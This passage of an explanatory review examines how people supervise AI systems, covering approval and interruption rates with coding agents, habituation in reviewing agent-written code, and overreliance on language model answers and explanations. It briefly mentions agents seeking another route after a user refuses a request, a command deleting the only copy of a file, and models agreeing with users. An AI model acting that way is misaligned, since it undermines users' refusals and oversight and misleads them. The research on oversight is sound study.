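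People who were sceptical of AI also caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task, so performance on the task can't have caused them. This result gives some support to the view that high trust leads to misses, though Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment did not. However, more than half of the participants never took the attitude survey, which asked about AI and automation in general rather than this aid.

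Some failures also affect people's opinion of an AI system more than others. In an image-based study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system meant to find people near railway tracks. Their ratings fell more when it missed somebody who was easy to see or in danger, or when it missed people in more of the images in a sequence. A learning model that counts every failure equally would leave out these differences.

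Reading medical images is closer to conflict detection than programming is, because a mark on a scan, like a conflict alert, directs the reader to something visible. An AI system that correctly marks most cancers leaves very few among the unmarked scans. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, so a radiologist might miss more of the unmarked cancers than they would without the AI. That prediction comes from experiments on rarity alone, and it could fail if the radiologist reads each scan before seeing the marks.

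### Approvals and interruptions at work

Usage records show how people supervise agents over months instead of hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent after a message from the user.)

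Neither trend is good evidence by itself, although the first looks like growing complacency and the second like growing vigilance. Users who are asked to approve every action can stop the agent at any request, so they have little need to interrupt it. Once they turn the requests off, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

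Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because careful and careless users can have almost the same rate. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. A user who rejects only those two approves 99.8% of the requests, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were bad, as Anthropic did when it planted one.

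*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs of people working with coding agents, reports that users interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they don't simply agree to everything. Objecting after the agent has acted works for bad code, which the agent can rewrite, but not for a command that has deleted the only copy of a file.

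People may also approve requests for reasons unrelated to trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that repeated approvals could reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing. One person had refused several requests and couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach was still consistent with those refusals.

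Handing over more work can also be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions. Each prompt from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise also reached verified success about twice as often as those with novices. A language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may have made the link between them appear stronger.

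Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for complacency in the review of finished code. Over seven months, 400 people completed 11,429 reviews of changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by human programmers in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

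Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable growth in trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But a check is worth less when failures are rarer, so reviewers who had correctly learned that the code was better should also have inspected it less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need to know how many faults reviewers let through, either by checking later bug reports or by planting faults in the code.

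### What limits the comparison with air traffic control

A conflict aid does one job, so an operator can learn something useful from its overall reliability. A language model may be excellent on one subject and poor on another, so a user who has asked only common questions learns little about how it handles obscure ones. Conflict aids can have weak spots too, such as unusual climbs, but an assistant that accepts any question has many more. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that this versatility can give users the illusion that a model is competent at everything. Users also can't reliably predict its errors from how hard a task is for a person, because these systems can fail at tasks that people find easy.

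Failure is also harder to define, because an answer may contain nine true statements and one false one. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being true, only about 60% of ten-statement answers are entirely correct. A user who thinks of the assistant as 95% reliable may be surprised by how many answers contain an error.

An AI assistant's errors can be hard to see. When a conflict aid misses a pair of aircraft, both are still on the radar display. But an invented fact in a fluent paragraph looks like the true ones around it, and the evidence against it may be in a document the user hasn't opened. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with their users, so an error may also match what the user already believed. In the emissions task, people caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits but only 31% of those they had to understand the reporting rules to spot,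 although the table and the rules were on the same screen.

Unlike most operators of conflict aids, the user of a language model can ask it for its reasons. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the error easier to spot. But the reasons may come from the same faulty source as the answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), explanations made people more accurate overall at checking factual claims, but when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

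*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in a step-by-step record of an agent's work. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Similarly, Gegoff and colleagues' more transparent aid for choosing vehicles sped up decisions but did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice when the aid was highly reliable.

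Checking an assistant's work can also take much longer than checking a pair of aircraft. Participants in the Python experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went to the repair. If a full check takes as long as writing the code by hand, a user who always checks saves no time by using the assistant. Being able to leave some work unchecked may therefore be part of the reason for using one.

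A provider can replace the model behind an assistant without telling its users. A user with months of good results may then judge the new model by the old one's record. Strickland and colleagues' participants were slow to track changes in an aid's reliability even though they learned after every decision whether it had been right, and users of a language model often don't find out. An update that makes the assistant better on average may still add errors on a subject the user seldom asks about, and the user could take months to see enough of them to notice.
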